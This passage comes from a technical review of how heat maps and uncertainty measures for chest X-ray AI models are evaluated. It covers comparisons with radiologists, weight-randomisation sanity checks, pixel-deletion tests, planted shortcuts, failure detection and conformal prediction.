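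Even an ideal heat map does not get a perfect score in this procedure. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models*, Vilouras, Stogiannidis and colleagues (2026) created smooth heat maps directly from radiologists' boxes, so each had the right position and size. Their IoU averaged only 0.68 over five thresholds. A developer could run a similar check for any method by converting the radiologists' outlines into maps as coarse as the model's and scoring those. If these maps also score 0.38 for nodules, a low score for the model is no evidence that its heat map highlighted the wrong place.

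For results to be comparable across studies, researchers have to report the threshold, the box rule, the relative size of the boxes and the score of a position control. They should also state whether they chose the threshold on the test images. ChestX-ray14 has no separate boxes for making such choices, and Qiu acknowledges choosing PACE's settings on the same boxes used to score it.

### Comparisons with radiologists' gaze

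Eye tracking records where radiologists look while reaching the conclusions that their outlines show. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used eye-tracking recordings of five radiologists who each read the same 91 chest X-rays and dictated a report. They turned each recording into a gaze map, brightest where the radiologist had looked longest, and compared these maps with Grad-CAM maps from classifiers.

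The first results were almost meaningless, because almost any map that covers the middle of the chest will resemble the gaze of radiologists, who spend most of their time looking at the lungs and heart. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, each radiologist's gaze map scored 0.632 against the average of the other four. A filled outline of the lungs and the space between them scored 0.637, although it contains no information about disease. The best Grad-CAM maps scored 0.437.

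Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each map's similarity to the average gaze across all the X-rays. The lung outline's score fell to −0.187, while the best Grad-CAM maps scored 0.029 and the radiologists 0.028. They conclude that heat maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does. But both scores are barely above 0, so after the correction neither the heat maps nor another radiologist's gaze resembled it much. On a second corrected measure, where 0.5 is chance, the radiologists scored 0.558 and Grad-CAM 0.529.

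Heat maps also shouldn't be expected to closely match where radiologists look, because the two serve different purposes. A radiologist looks at the top of each lung to rule out a pneumothorax, even when there is nothing to see, while a heat map for "pneumothorax" is meant to show what influenced one score. The best match came from adding up the heat maps for all 14 of the classifier's labels, whether or not the finding was present, and nobody would show a clinician that combination to explain a diagnosis.

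### Radiologists' ratings of heat maps

Radiologists can also judge a heat map without drawing anything. Vilouras and colleagues selected 50 pairs of an X-ray and a text description for each of eight findings, and asked two radiologists, with three and four years' experience, to rate the heat maps from 1 (mostly irrelevant areas) to 5 (mostly relevant areas). The average ratings were 3.27 and 3.22, a little above "moderate".

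These heat maps came from a model that generates X-rays from text. The researchers gave it an existing X-ray and a phrase naming a finding and its location, and the map showed which parts of the image the model associated with those words. The phrase therefore gave the model part of the answer, and the model made no diagnosis for the map to explain.

The ratings agreed moderately with the numerical scores. The correlation with IoU was 0.46 for one radiologist and 0.43 for the other. It was higher, at 0.60 and 0.54, for the contrast-to-noise ratio, which compares the map's brightness inside and outside the radiologist's box without using a threshold:

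contrast-to-noise ratio = (mean inside − mean outside) ÷ √(variance inside + variance outside)

IoU and contrast-to-noise ratio can rank findings differently. On the main test set, the model had a lower IoU for pneumothorax (0.15) than for cardiomegaly (0.44), but a higher contrast-to-noise ratio (1.38 versus 1.13). A map can be clearly brighter over a small pocket of air and still cover far too much of the area around it. The contrast-to-noise ratio may be more useful to a clinician who only needs to know where to look.

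Some of the correlation comes from the study's design, because the rating scale covered overlap with relevant areas. The ratings therefore confirm that IoU and contrast capture part of what radiologists mean by a well-placed map. Both the ratings and these scores measure plausibility.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) obtained much harsher judgements in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*. They explained a classifier using heat maps from Grad-CAM and from LIME and SHAP, two methods that hide parts of the image. A radiologist with more than ten years' experience scored the heat maps for 40 X-rays with lung cancer and 20 healthy ones, from 0 (fully irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Most of the scores for all three methods were 0. The radiologist noted that the maps often highlighted healthy lung or areas outside the lungs.

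The same radiologist gave much higher scores to XpertXAI, a concept-based model developed by Rafferty and colleagues. It explains its output with the two clinical features it scores highest, such as "mass" and "irregular hilum" (the hilum is where vessels and airways enter the lung). The radiologist gave a 3 to all its explanations for healthy X-rays and to most of those for cancer. The radiologist's main complaint was that the model sometimes labelled a mass as a nodule or a nodule as a mass.

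This is a small study, and the comparison somewhat favoured XpertXAI. A consultant radiologist had chosen XpertXAI's concepts, so its explanations already used terms a radiologist would consider relevant. It could output "unremarkable" for a healthy X-ray, while a heat map has to highlight something. The classifier behind the heat maps was also worse than XpertXAI at identifying the disease. Still, a radiologist who sees a bright patch outside the lungs has good reason to reject it as a guide to the tumour.

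### What disagreement means

A heat map can differ from radiologists' annotations by more than the radiologists differ from each other and still be correct, whereas a mask that differs this much contains an error. If a model relies on a chest drain to identify a pneumothorax, an accurate heat map may highlight the drain and miss the pneumothorax completely.

Saporta and colleagues illustrated the problem by imagining good and bad models combined with good and bad heat map methods. The table adapts their example and includes a case where an unfaithful map matches the radiologist's annotation by accident.

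| | Faithful heat map | Unfaithful heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the finding | Agrees with the radiologist | Often disagrees, and may lead a hospital to reject a sound model |
| Model relies on something else | Disagrees, and correctly exposes the problem | May disagree, or may agree and hide the problem |

Three of the four combinations can produce a low score, and two can produce a high one. In CheXlocalize, for example, the hit rate for support devices was 36%, which has two possible explanations. The classifier may have recognised some patients with devices by other signs, such as the look of an X-ray taken at the bedside, so a map that missed the device could have been faithful. In that case, the developer should fix the classifier. Or the classifier may have used the tubes, but a map of 14 by 14 values was too coarse to follow them. In that case, the developer should replace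 the heat map.

Comparing several explanation methods on the same model can help a little in determining whether low ratings come from the model or the methods. In the lung cancer study, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explained the same classifier, but their brightest pixels overlapped very little. Some variation is normal because the methods define influence differently. But if the classifier had consistently relied on one obvious wrong feature, all three methods should have highlighted it, so at least some of the low ratings probably came from the methods.

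Choosing a heat map method by its agreement with radiologists can therefore do harm, because it favours methods that highlight likely places for disease regardless of what the model used, and penalises methods that reveal a shortcut. Agreement with radiologists and faithfulness to the model can conflict in practice. PACE beat the position control on more findings than either standard method did, but it was less faithful to the classifier.

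Many clinicians, however, use a heat map to find the lesion rather than to investigate the model, and Saporta and colleagues noted that many large vendors of chest X-ray software displayed findings with heat maps. An emergency physician who sees "pneumothorax" and a bright patch will look at the patch. If the patch lies over the chest drain, it may accurately show the classifier's behaviour and still draw the physician's attention away from the air. For this reader, a misplaced map is an error, so agreement with radiologists is the right test, provided that the study includes a position control and reports false alarms.

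The reply is strongest for a classifier that has no other way to show a location. Developers need its heat map to detect shortcuts and physicians need it to find the air, and one map can serve both only when the classifier relies on the air itself. A segmentation tool doesn't have this conflict, because the mask already shows the location. Comparison with radiologists' outlines should be the test of whether the mask is good enough, and when the heat map differs from the mask, the developer should find out what the model is using there.

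## Testing whether a heat map reflects the model's computation

When a heat map highlights the wrong place, comparing it with a radiologist's outline can't show whether the model or the map is wrong. Researchers learn more by changing the model or the image and checking whether the map changes accordingly. They can replace what the model has learned with random numbers, hide the pixels the map highlights, or train a model to depend on a shortcut they planted. Most published tests used classifiers, and the main ones on segmentation models used photographs, not X-rays.

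### Randomising the model's weights

A network's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they hold everything it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights with random numbers and recomputed the heat map for the same image. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so if its heat map still looks like the original, the original map didn't depend on what the network had learned.

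"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output and working back towards the image, and compared the heat maps after each step. It also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images, reaching more than 95% accuracy on them in this study, but does no better than guessing on new ones. Its heat maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

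Grad-CAM and the plain gradient map, which shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, both passed these tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. The failing maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without any trained model. On a chest X-ray, such a filter would trace the ribs, the heart and the edge of a collapsed lung, so a clinician might well find the picture convincing.

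Some results depend on how researchers compare the maps. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Its map of a bird still showed the bird after researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against "bird", but fell to zero almost at once when they included the sign. An overlay that shows only the strength of each pixel's influence would hide this difference from a clinician.

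### Weight randomisation on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) tested eight heat map methods on classifiers for pneumothorax and pneumonia. They compared maps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and structure, with identical images scoring 1. A method passed if randomising the classifier's weights changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray did.

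The table sets six of the methods beside the 2018 results. XRAI, which highlights whole regions instead of single pixels, is a later method.

| Method | Everyday images, 2018 | Pneumothorax X-rays | Pneumonia X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gradient map | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Depends on the comparison | Fail | Fail |
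| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

Only Grad-CAM passed throughout. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), a shorter study of pneumonia X-rays, also found it the most sensitive to random weights and shuffled labels. The two guided methods went from fail to pass, so whether a method passes also depends on the images and the pass mark.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) supports this reading. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape. It compared a model trained to name the digit, a model trained to name the shape, and a random network. Guided backpropagation and the gradient map both passed this version of the test. If an image contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the model has learned anything. A chest X-ray contains many structures, which may partly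 explain why the guided methods passed there. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises the version of the test that starts at the output layer.

A method passes the randomisation test if its map changes when the network is randomised, but the original map may still be uninformative. Arun and colleagues also measured how well the maps located the disease before and after randomisation. Guided backpropagation had passed the test, but on pneumonia X-rays they found no significant difference in localisation between the trained network and the random one.

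XRAI, by contrast, located the disease best but failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Arun and colleagues scored location with a measure that is highest when a map covers the outlined disease and nothing else, across all thresholds. A perfect map scores 1, and a map of random values would score about 0.01 for a typical pneumothorax. XRAI scored 0.224. For comparison, the researchers averaged the outlines from their training and validation images into one picture and used it as the heat map for every patient. It scored 0.142, and XRAI was the only method that did significantly better. A hospital that chose the method with the best location score would have picked one whose maps depended too little on the model's weights.

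A U-Net trained to segment pneumothorax scored 0.404 on the same measure. It had an advantage because its training labels, unlike the classifiers', showed where the air was. Arun and colleagues recommend a segmentation or detection model when the aim is to locate the disease.

### Whether a second model gives the same map

Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the heat maps from the two networks. For pneumothorax, structural similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, to 0.643 for XRAI. The highest similarity between two different types of network was 0.487. The masks from two separately trained U-Nets had a similarity of 0.976.

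The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of masks. Most of a pneumothorax mask is empty, so two masks match over nearly all of the image even when their outlines differ. Still, the result means that radiologists may see quite different heat maps after a vendor retrains a classifier, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

Repeatability alone can't prove whether a map is faithful. Faithful maps can differ between networks, because two networks can reach the same answer from different parts of the image, and an edge detector would produce the same map for every network without reflecting what any of them computed.

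*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) has since applied the randomisation test to models that draw boxes around objects, a task closer to segmentation. On a segmentation model, however, a heat map that only repeats the model's pixel scores would pass the test, although it tells the clinician nothing new. Randomising the weights destroys the mask, so the heat map would change completely too. A developer therefore needs a further test to find out whether the map identifies the pixels that matter to the model's output.

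### Hiding and restoring highlighted pixels

In a deletion test, the software hides the pixels that the heat map ranks highest and runs the model again. If those pixels matter, the output should fall sharply. An insertion test starts from a blank image, restores the highest-ranked pixels and measures how much of the output returns.

Sakib and colleagues designed a benchmark of this kind for segmentation, along with a heat map method called Dual-Evidence Attribution. They used everyday photographs and measured the region score, the mean probability inside a fixed region. The software hides the highest-ranked 20% of pixels inside the region and records the drop in the score. In a separate run, it hides the highest-ranked 20% of pixels outside the region.

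- target drop = (original score − score with inside pixels hidden) ÷ original score
- off-target drop = (original score − score with outside pixels hidden) ÷ original score
- leakage = off-target drop ÷ target drop, ignoring minus signs

For example, suppose a mask has a region score of 0.90. Hiding the top pixels inside it lowers the score to 0.45, so the target drop is (0.90 − 0.45) ÷ 0.90, or 0.50. Hiding the top pixels outside it lowers the score to 0.72, so the off-target drop is (0.90 − 0.72) ÷ 0.90, or 0.20. Dividing the off-target drop by the target drop gives a leakage of 0.40.

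The target drop needs to be compared with the drop from hiding randomly chosen pixels, because hiding any fifth of a pneumothorax is likely to lower the score somewhat. If hiding a random fifth also lowered the score to 0.45, the heat map's ranking would be no better than chance.

Sakib and colleagues compared four methods. A map built by hiding one patch at a time had the largest target drops and the smallest off-target drops. This result is partly circular, because the test and the method both replace hidden pixels with the same mean value. Dual-Evidence Attribution combines the hidden-patch map with an elementwise gradient map and gives extra weight to pixels that both highlight. It had a larger target drop than the gradient map alone in all 17 runs, but a smaller one than the hidden-patch map.

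The insertion test reversed the ranking. On one dataset, the pooled gradient map, equivalent to Seg-Grad-CAM, gained 0.281, while the hidden-patch map gained 0.097. Sakib and colleagues think insertion favours broad maps and advise against ranking methods by it alone. A vendor who reports only one of the two tests may have chosen the one that gave the better result.

They also took the region from the human-drawn reference, not from the model's own mask. This makes methods easier to compare, but it leaves out false alarms, the case clinicians care about most. In a false alarm the reference mask is empty, so the region to explain has to be the model's incorrect mask.

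### What leakage means on a chest X-ray

On a chest X-ray, the meaning of leakage depends on what the software hid. The 0.40 in the example could come from valid anatomical context, such as the ribs and the opposite lung, or from a chest drain, and the number alone doesn't show which.

Measuring leakage can also penalise the more faithful heat map. If the model relies on the drain, a faithful map ranks the drain highly, so the test hides it and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.72. An unfaithful map ranks the drain low, so the test hides mostly pixels that have little effect on the score, which falls only to 0.88. The unfaithful map's leakage is about 0.04, so it gets the better result even though it does not highlight the shortcut.

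The comparison is more uneven for small findings because the benchmark hides a fifth of the pixels inside the region and a fifth of those outside. For a pneumothorax that covers 0.8% of the image, the outside test hides 124 times as many pixels. A large drop in the outside test may then reflect the damage to the X-ray more than what the model relied on. Hiding equal numbers of pixels would make the two drops easier to compare.

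Ignoring the minus sign also means that a rise in the region score is counted as a drop. For one network and one set of photographs, the elementwise gradient map had an average off-target drop of about 2.57. A true fall can't exceed 1, because the region score can't go below 0, so hiding outside pixels must have raised the score in some images, in at least one to more than three times its original value. On an X-ray, such a rise would mean that something outside the mask had been lowering the score, which is the opposite of a drain that supports the mask.

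A signed drop for each structure, such as the drain or the ribs, would tell a radiologist more than a single leakage figure.

### The objection that hidden pixels make unnatural images

As with occlusion maps, the model's output may change because of the grey patches themselves, which look like nothing on a real X-ray. This objection applies to every test that hides pixels, and researchers have only partly answered it.

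Sakib and colleagues cite a test by Hooker and colleagues, called ROAR. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model has been trained on images with grey squares, the squares are no longer unfamiliar input. But the result describes the new model, not the one the clinician uses. The new model may also learn to rely on whatever remains, and the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. For example, a grey crescent along the edge of the lung would strongly suggest pneumothorax.

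A simpler answer is to hide another area of the same size and shape, using the same fill. Both images are unnatural in much the same way, so the difference between the two drops is better evidence than either drop alone. The match is still imperfect on an X-ray, because a grey patch stands out more against dark lung than against the heart.

Developers can edit a tube or drain out of the image and fill the gap with realistic tissue, much as the system for children's X-rays described earlier does. This comes closest to testing what a radiologist would ask: whether the mask would still be there without the drain. But if the editing leaves a faint line where the drain was, the model may still recognise the drain, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the drain doesn't matter.

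### Planting a known shortcut

Nobody knows in advance what a correct heat map for a trained model looks like. A developer can get a better idea by training a model to depend on a known feature. For example, the developer of a pneumothorax tool could add a small white square to the corner of every training X-ray that shows a pneumothorax and leave the others unmarked.

The developer then has to check whether the model uses the square. If removing it from an X-ray lowers the region score from 0.80 to 0.50, the model depends on it, and a faithful heat map should rank the square among the most influential areas. If removing it changes nothing, the model does not use the shortcut, and a heat map that leaves the square dark is correct.

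This check matters more for segmentation than for classification, because a segmentation model may depend less on a square in the corner than a classifier would. The square can indicate whether there is air but not where to draw the outline, so the model still has to learn what air looks like.

A white square also has sharp edges, and a heat map that just traces edges would highlight it for any model. To rule this out, the developer can train a second model on X-rays in which the squares appear equally often with and without a pneumothorax. A good method highlights the square for the first model but not for the second.

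*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applies the same logic to images containing two objects, where the researchers decided which object determined the label. The methods generally highlighted that object. But those images were much simpler than X-rays, and published tests with planted shortcuts in chest X-ray segmentation models are hard to find.

A heat map that reveals a white square may still miss a real shortcut such as a drain, which is thin, may cross the finding, and may influence the model in only some patients. A harder test would plant a faint tube-like line in 60% or 80% of the positive images instead of all of them. It would also help to show the maps to radiologists who don't know about the line, since a highlighted shortcut is useful only if someone notices it.

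### Shortcuts in real datasets

The best evidence that pneumothorax classifiers rely on drains came from comparing patients with and without drains, which doesn't require heat maps. For one classifier, heat maps then helped explain the false alarms by highlighting catheter tips. Heat maps seem to work better for following up on a suspected shortcut than for finding one nobody has thought of.

Arun and colleagues acknowledge that much of a chest tube may lie outside the outlined pneumothorax, so a map that correctly highlighted the tube would have scored lower in their location test.

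Some shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. *Checklist for Responsible Deep Learning Modeling of Medical Images* (Hryniewska, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 25 studies that used explainable AI on chest images of COVID-19 patients. Several of these studies took their normal and pneumonia X-rays from a collection of children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 images came mainly from adults, a model could tell the groups apart by chest size and bone maturity. Its heat map might cover the lungs and ribs and look reasonable even though the model was relying on signs of age.

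The review also lists a CT collection in which the COVID-19 images were PNG files and the normal ones JPG files. JPG compression leaves faint traces throughout an image. A model could learn to detect these traces, and no bright patch on a heat map would reveal that it had. A developer could find this shortcut by saving all the images in the same format and testing the model again. These datasets made shortcuts possible, but their composition doesn't prove that any of the models used one.

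There is less evidence for chest X-ray segmentation. It is still unclear whether a chest drain can cause a model to output a pneumothorax mask for a patient whose lung has re-expanded, and whether a heat map would show the drain's influence.

### Better-looking maps that explain less

Several studies have found that the heat map that matches the diseased area better reflects the model's computation less well. Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025), in *TransUNet-GradCAM*, compared two methods on a segmentation model for photographs of diabetic foot ulcers. In Grad-CAM's maps, 87% of the total brightness fell inside the ulcer, compared with 10% for attention rollout, which combines the weights that a transformer network gives to different parts of the image. Yet attention rollout did better on a combined deletion and insertion test.

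The advantage was small (0.15 standard deviations), and the statistical evidence for it is weak. The difference was not significant with 50 images (p = 0.058) but was with 200 (p = 0.038). If the researchers added images because the first result narrowly missed significance, the second p-value overstates the evidence. Both methods also scored below 0, where a good map should score above 0. The study is better evidence that a tidy overlay can be unfaithful than that attention rollout is a good explanation.

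Qiu found a clearer pattern with PACE, which improves overlap with radiologists' boxes by multiplying a classifier's heat map by a map of unusual areas. Qiu divided each X-ray into a 16-by-16 grid, hid one cell at a time and recorded how much the classifier's score changed. The table gives the rank correlation between those changes and each heat map, where 1 means the cells rank in the same order and 0 means no relation.

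| Classifier and dataset | Class activation mapping | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ChestX-ray14 | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-50, ChestX-ray14 | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.105 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, ChestX-ray14 | 0.192 | 0.177 | 0.145 |
| CheXlocalize | 0.238 | 0.197 | 0.139 |

PACE was last every time because half of it, the map of unusual areas, comes from a separate network and doesn't involve the classifier. Randomising the classifier's weights would leave that half unchanged. Qiu describes PACE as "a localizer, not an explanation of the model".

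The other two methods weren't very faithful either, as none of their correlations reached 0.24. The correlations may be low partly because the test compared a 7-by-7 map with a 16-by-16 grid and filled the hidden cells with grey. A second measure, which involved deleting more and more pixels, ranked the three methods differently from one network to another. The order in the table is consistent, but it comes from a single type of test.

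*SegX* (Zhang, Zhu and Luo, 2025) restricts heat maps to clinically relevant areas more directly. It trains a separate segmentation model to outline those areas, then multiplies the classifier's heat map by the resulting mask. This erases highlighted pixels outside the mask but can't add any that the heat map missed. On a collection of 3,583 chest X-rays, the method raised the IoU with the reference annotations only slightly, for example from 0.033 to 0.035 for Grad-CAM on one network and from 0.061 to 0.068 for SHAP on another.

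The gain from masking is small, and masking can seriously mislead clinicians if the classifier uses a shortcut. If 60 of the heat map's 100 brightest pixels lie on a chest drain and 40 on the pneumothorax, a good mask of the pneumothorax removes the 60. The clinician then sees a map that lies entirely on the pneumothorax, although the classifier still depends on the drain as much as before. Zhang and colleagues warn that hiding the background may lead clinicians to overestimate a model's reliability. They suggest also reporting how much the original heat map overlapped with the mask, so that a low value can serve as a warning.

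A SegX map shows where the classifier's heat map and the segmentation model's mask overlap. A PACE map shows where the X-ray looks unusual in a way that fits the suspected finding. Either map could help an emergency physician who has only a classifier and wants to know where to look, provided that the display labels the map as a suggested location. A radiologist who doubts the diagnosis cannot use either map to learn what the classifier relied on.

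A segmentation tool's mask already gives the location, so trimming the heat map to fit the mask would remove the area outside it, the only part that could show something new. Before relying on such a map, a hospital should ask the vendor whether anything other than the model's computation went into it, and ask to see the untrimmed version.

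## Warning the reader that a mask may be wrong

The tests described so far need either a reference outline or time to edit the X-ray and run the model again. A radiologist working through a list of X-rays has neither. A signal that a particular mask is doubtful, computed without a reference outline, would help. In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, radiologists ranked such a signal, the model's confidence, above the quality of its explanations.

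### Failure detection and its score

Failure detection means telling wrong outputs from right ones, case by case, without a reference to compare them with. Unlike a classifier's answer, a mask can be partly right, so someone has to decide how much error counts as failure. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which concerns CT and MRI, counts the segmentation of a structure as a failure if its Dice score is below 0.7.

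The usual score is again AUROC. Here it is the chance that a random correct output has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is still no better than guessing. Suppose three correct masks have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a correct mask with a wrong one, and the correct mask has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

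When errors are rare, a warning with a good score can still produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 masks are wrong, and the warning flags 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 good masks. Only about 30% of the flagged masks are then wrong.

### Heat maps as a warning sign

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps can warn readers that a classifier may be wrong. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the USA. They then tested both models on X-rays from other NIH patients, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, each about one finding on one X-ray. Depending on the model and site, 47% to 66% of the findings the models reported were false alarms.

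The researchers summarised each heat map by its anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the map's total brightness inside the chest region) ÷ (share of the image that the region covers)

If 60% of the brightness falls in a region covering 40% of the image, enrichment is 60/40, or 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image makes scores comparable across hospitals, since some frame the chest more tightly than others.

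The maps were poor at locating disease. At Stanford, the Grad-CAM hit rate was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. But a map that misses the finding can still help detect errors if maps for wrong answers look different from maps for right ones.

The table gives failure-detection scores for the findings that the convolutional network reported. Confidence here is the distance between the model's score and its decision threshold. The last column compares two error detectors fitted at NIH, one with enrichment and one without. Both use confidence and how closely the model's outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image agree.

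| Site | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

Adding enrichment changed the transformer's score by at most 0.005. Allowing for statistical error, Chapagai and colleagues rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

Adding the heat map made the convolutional network's error detector worse in Hanoi. At NIH, after the researchers accounted for the other two signals, maps concentrated on the chest (those with high enrichment) were associated with slightly more wrong answers, so the detector learned to treat them as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such maps were associated with right answers. Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of findings, because enrichment barely helped detect errors within most individual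 findings at either site. Keeping only the more confident half of the reported findings lowered the share of false alarms in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50.3% in Hanoi and raised it slightly at NIH.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from these maps. In the convolutional network, the class score is the average of the class activation map plus a constant, and Grad-CAM shows the same map without its negative values. If a map of 100 cells averages 2.5 and the constant is −1.0, the score is 1.5. Moving all the bright cells from the lung to the shoulder would leave the score at 1.5. The map only shows how the score is distributed over the image, so it isn't independent evidence that the score is right. A segmentation heat map taken at the network's final layer has a similar weakness, because it repeats the pixel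 scores.

Even so, enrichment could still be useful in principle because, unlike the score, it measures where the brightness lies. It could have exposed false alarms based on areas outside the chest, but the convolutional network's false alarms were based mostly on the chest.

Heat maps did help somewhat with missed findings. When the researchers refitted the detector using labels from the new hospitals, enrichment raised the score by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and external site. They would still rather use such labels to adjust thresholds, and the Stanford results support that preference. There, the convolutional network's sensitivity for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% with the NIH threshold, although the network still ranked patients fairly well.

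In the study, only 16 X-rays from Stanford and 18 from Hanoi showed a pneumothorax, and no radiologist used the maps to look for errors. Enrichment is also only one way to summarise a map. Nobody appears to have run the same test on heat maps for segmentation, so the result is only a reason to doubt them.

### Pixel probabilities

A segmentation model already computes a probability for every pixel, and the cheapest uncertainty map comes straight from these. *IMPACT-Seg* uses entropy, which for a single structure is:

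uncertainty = −[p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability that the pixel belongs to the structure. The result is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.47 when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.14 when p is 0.98.

Suppose fluid in the lung blurs the left border of a patient's heart, and the model's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over 32 pixels there. On the sharp right border, it falls by the same amount over 2 pixels. The uncertainty map shows a broad band on the left and a thin line on the right, as a radiologist would hope.

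The probabilities also need to be calibrated, meaning they match how often the model is right. Of 1,000 pixels with a probability of 0.8, about 800 should lie inside the radiologist's outline. If only 650 do, the model is overconfident. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number. In this example, dividing by 2.24 lowers 0.8 to the observed 0.65 and 0.98 to 0.85.

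Temperature scaling leaves the order of the pixels unchanged, so it can't expose a confident error. If a pad of fat beside the heart has a sharper edge than the heart, the model may trace the fat's edge and give the pixels just inside it a 0.98 probability of being heart. After scaling, those pixels still have a higher probability than the pixels that started at 0.65, even though the outline is in the wrong place.

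Turning an uncertainty map into one warning for the whole mask is difficult because most pixels are background that is easy to label. In *Beyond Ground Truth* (2026), a dental model labelled 98.7% of pixels correctly but had a Dice of only 0.70. The correlation between its confidence and the true Dice was −0.14, so the more confident masks were, if anything, slightly worse. Developers can instead average the uncertainty inside the mask or along its border, but not when the mask is empty. *IMPACT-Seg* excludes from its main scores any structures that the model missed entirely, and reports them separately as undetectable failures. For pneumothorax, these are the errors that matter most. When the mask is empty, the highest pixel probability in the lungs or a separate classifier's score would still give the radiologist some indication of a possible miss.

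### Disagreement between models or repeated runs

Software can also compare several masks for the same X-ray. These may come from separately trained models, from one model given slightly altered copies of the image (test-time augmentation), or from one model with random parts switched off on each run (Monte Carlo dropout). *IMPACT-Seg* trains five models and measures, at each point, the share whose label differs from the majority label.

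On the blurred heart, five models might place the left border at columns 700, 704, 709, 716 and 722. A pixel at column 712 is then inside the heart for two models and outside it for three, so its disagreement is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. The borders also give a range for the cardiothoracic ratio. If all five models put the right border at column 308 and the chest is 800 pixels wide, the ratio runs from 0.49 to 0.52. A clinician who uses a cut-off of 0.50 learns more from that range than from a coloured band.

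In *CheXmask-U*, Cosarinsky, Gaggion and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to the lungs and heart on chest X-rays. Their model describes each organ by a fixed set of points along its outline. It encodes the X-ray once as a range of plausible shapes and draws 50 outlines from that range. Each point's uncertainty is the standard deviation of its position across these outlines. They have published these values for every set of masks in *CheXmask*.

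On 255 X-rays that two experts had annotated by hand, the correlation between a point's uncertainty and its actual error was about 0.6. More uncertain points therefore tended to have larger errors, but with many exceptions. Monte Carlo dropout did equally well but took about 16 times as long. The new method did better than the pixel-based ones in another comparison, based on whole images, but that comparison averaged uncertainty over the experts' own outlines, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient.

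Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every version makes. Five models trained on the same labels may all follow the fat pad without disagreeing. Comparing models with different designs and training data is a better check. *Instruction-Guided Lesion Segmentation for Chest X-rays with Automatically Generated Large-Scale Dataset* (2025) compares the masks of two anatomy models and discards an X-ray if the outer edges of the lungs or the bottom of the heart differ too much. This can catch an error that only one model makes, but it doesn't show which model is wrong.

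### Regions with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction uses past errors on X-rays with known outlines to estimate how far the true border could be from the mask, which an uncertainty map doesn't show. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (2025) widens the mask step by step until it covers enough of the true structure.

Suppose a developer has 99 X-rays on which radiologists outlined the heart, and wants the widened mask to cover at least 95% of the heart in 90% of patients. For each X-ray, the software finds how many pixels wide a band around the mask must be to reach 95%. It then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 widths, because 0.90 × (99 + 1) is 90. If that width is 6 pixels, the software draws a 6-pixel band around every new mask.

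The band has the same width at sharp and blurred borders. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) describes a common alternative, which lowers the probability threshold until the average share of missed pixels is small enough. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 would move the example heart's blurred left border outwards by 12 pixels and its sharp right border by less than 1. But this method needs the model's probabilities. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* points out that its own probability-based maps can't be applied directly to commercial systems for this reason, whereas widening the mask is still possible.

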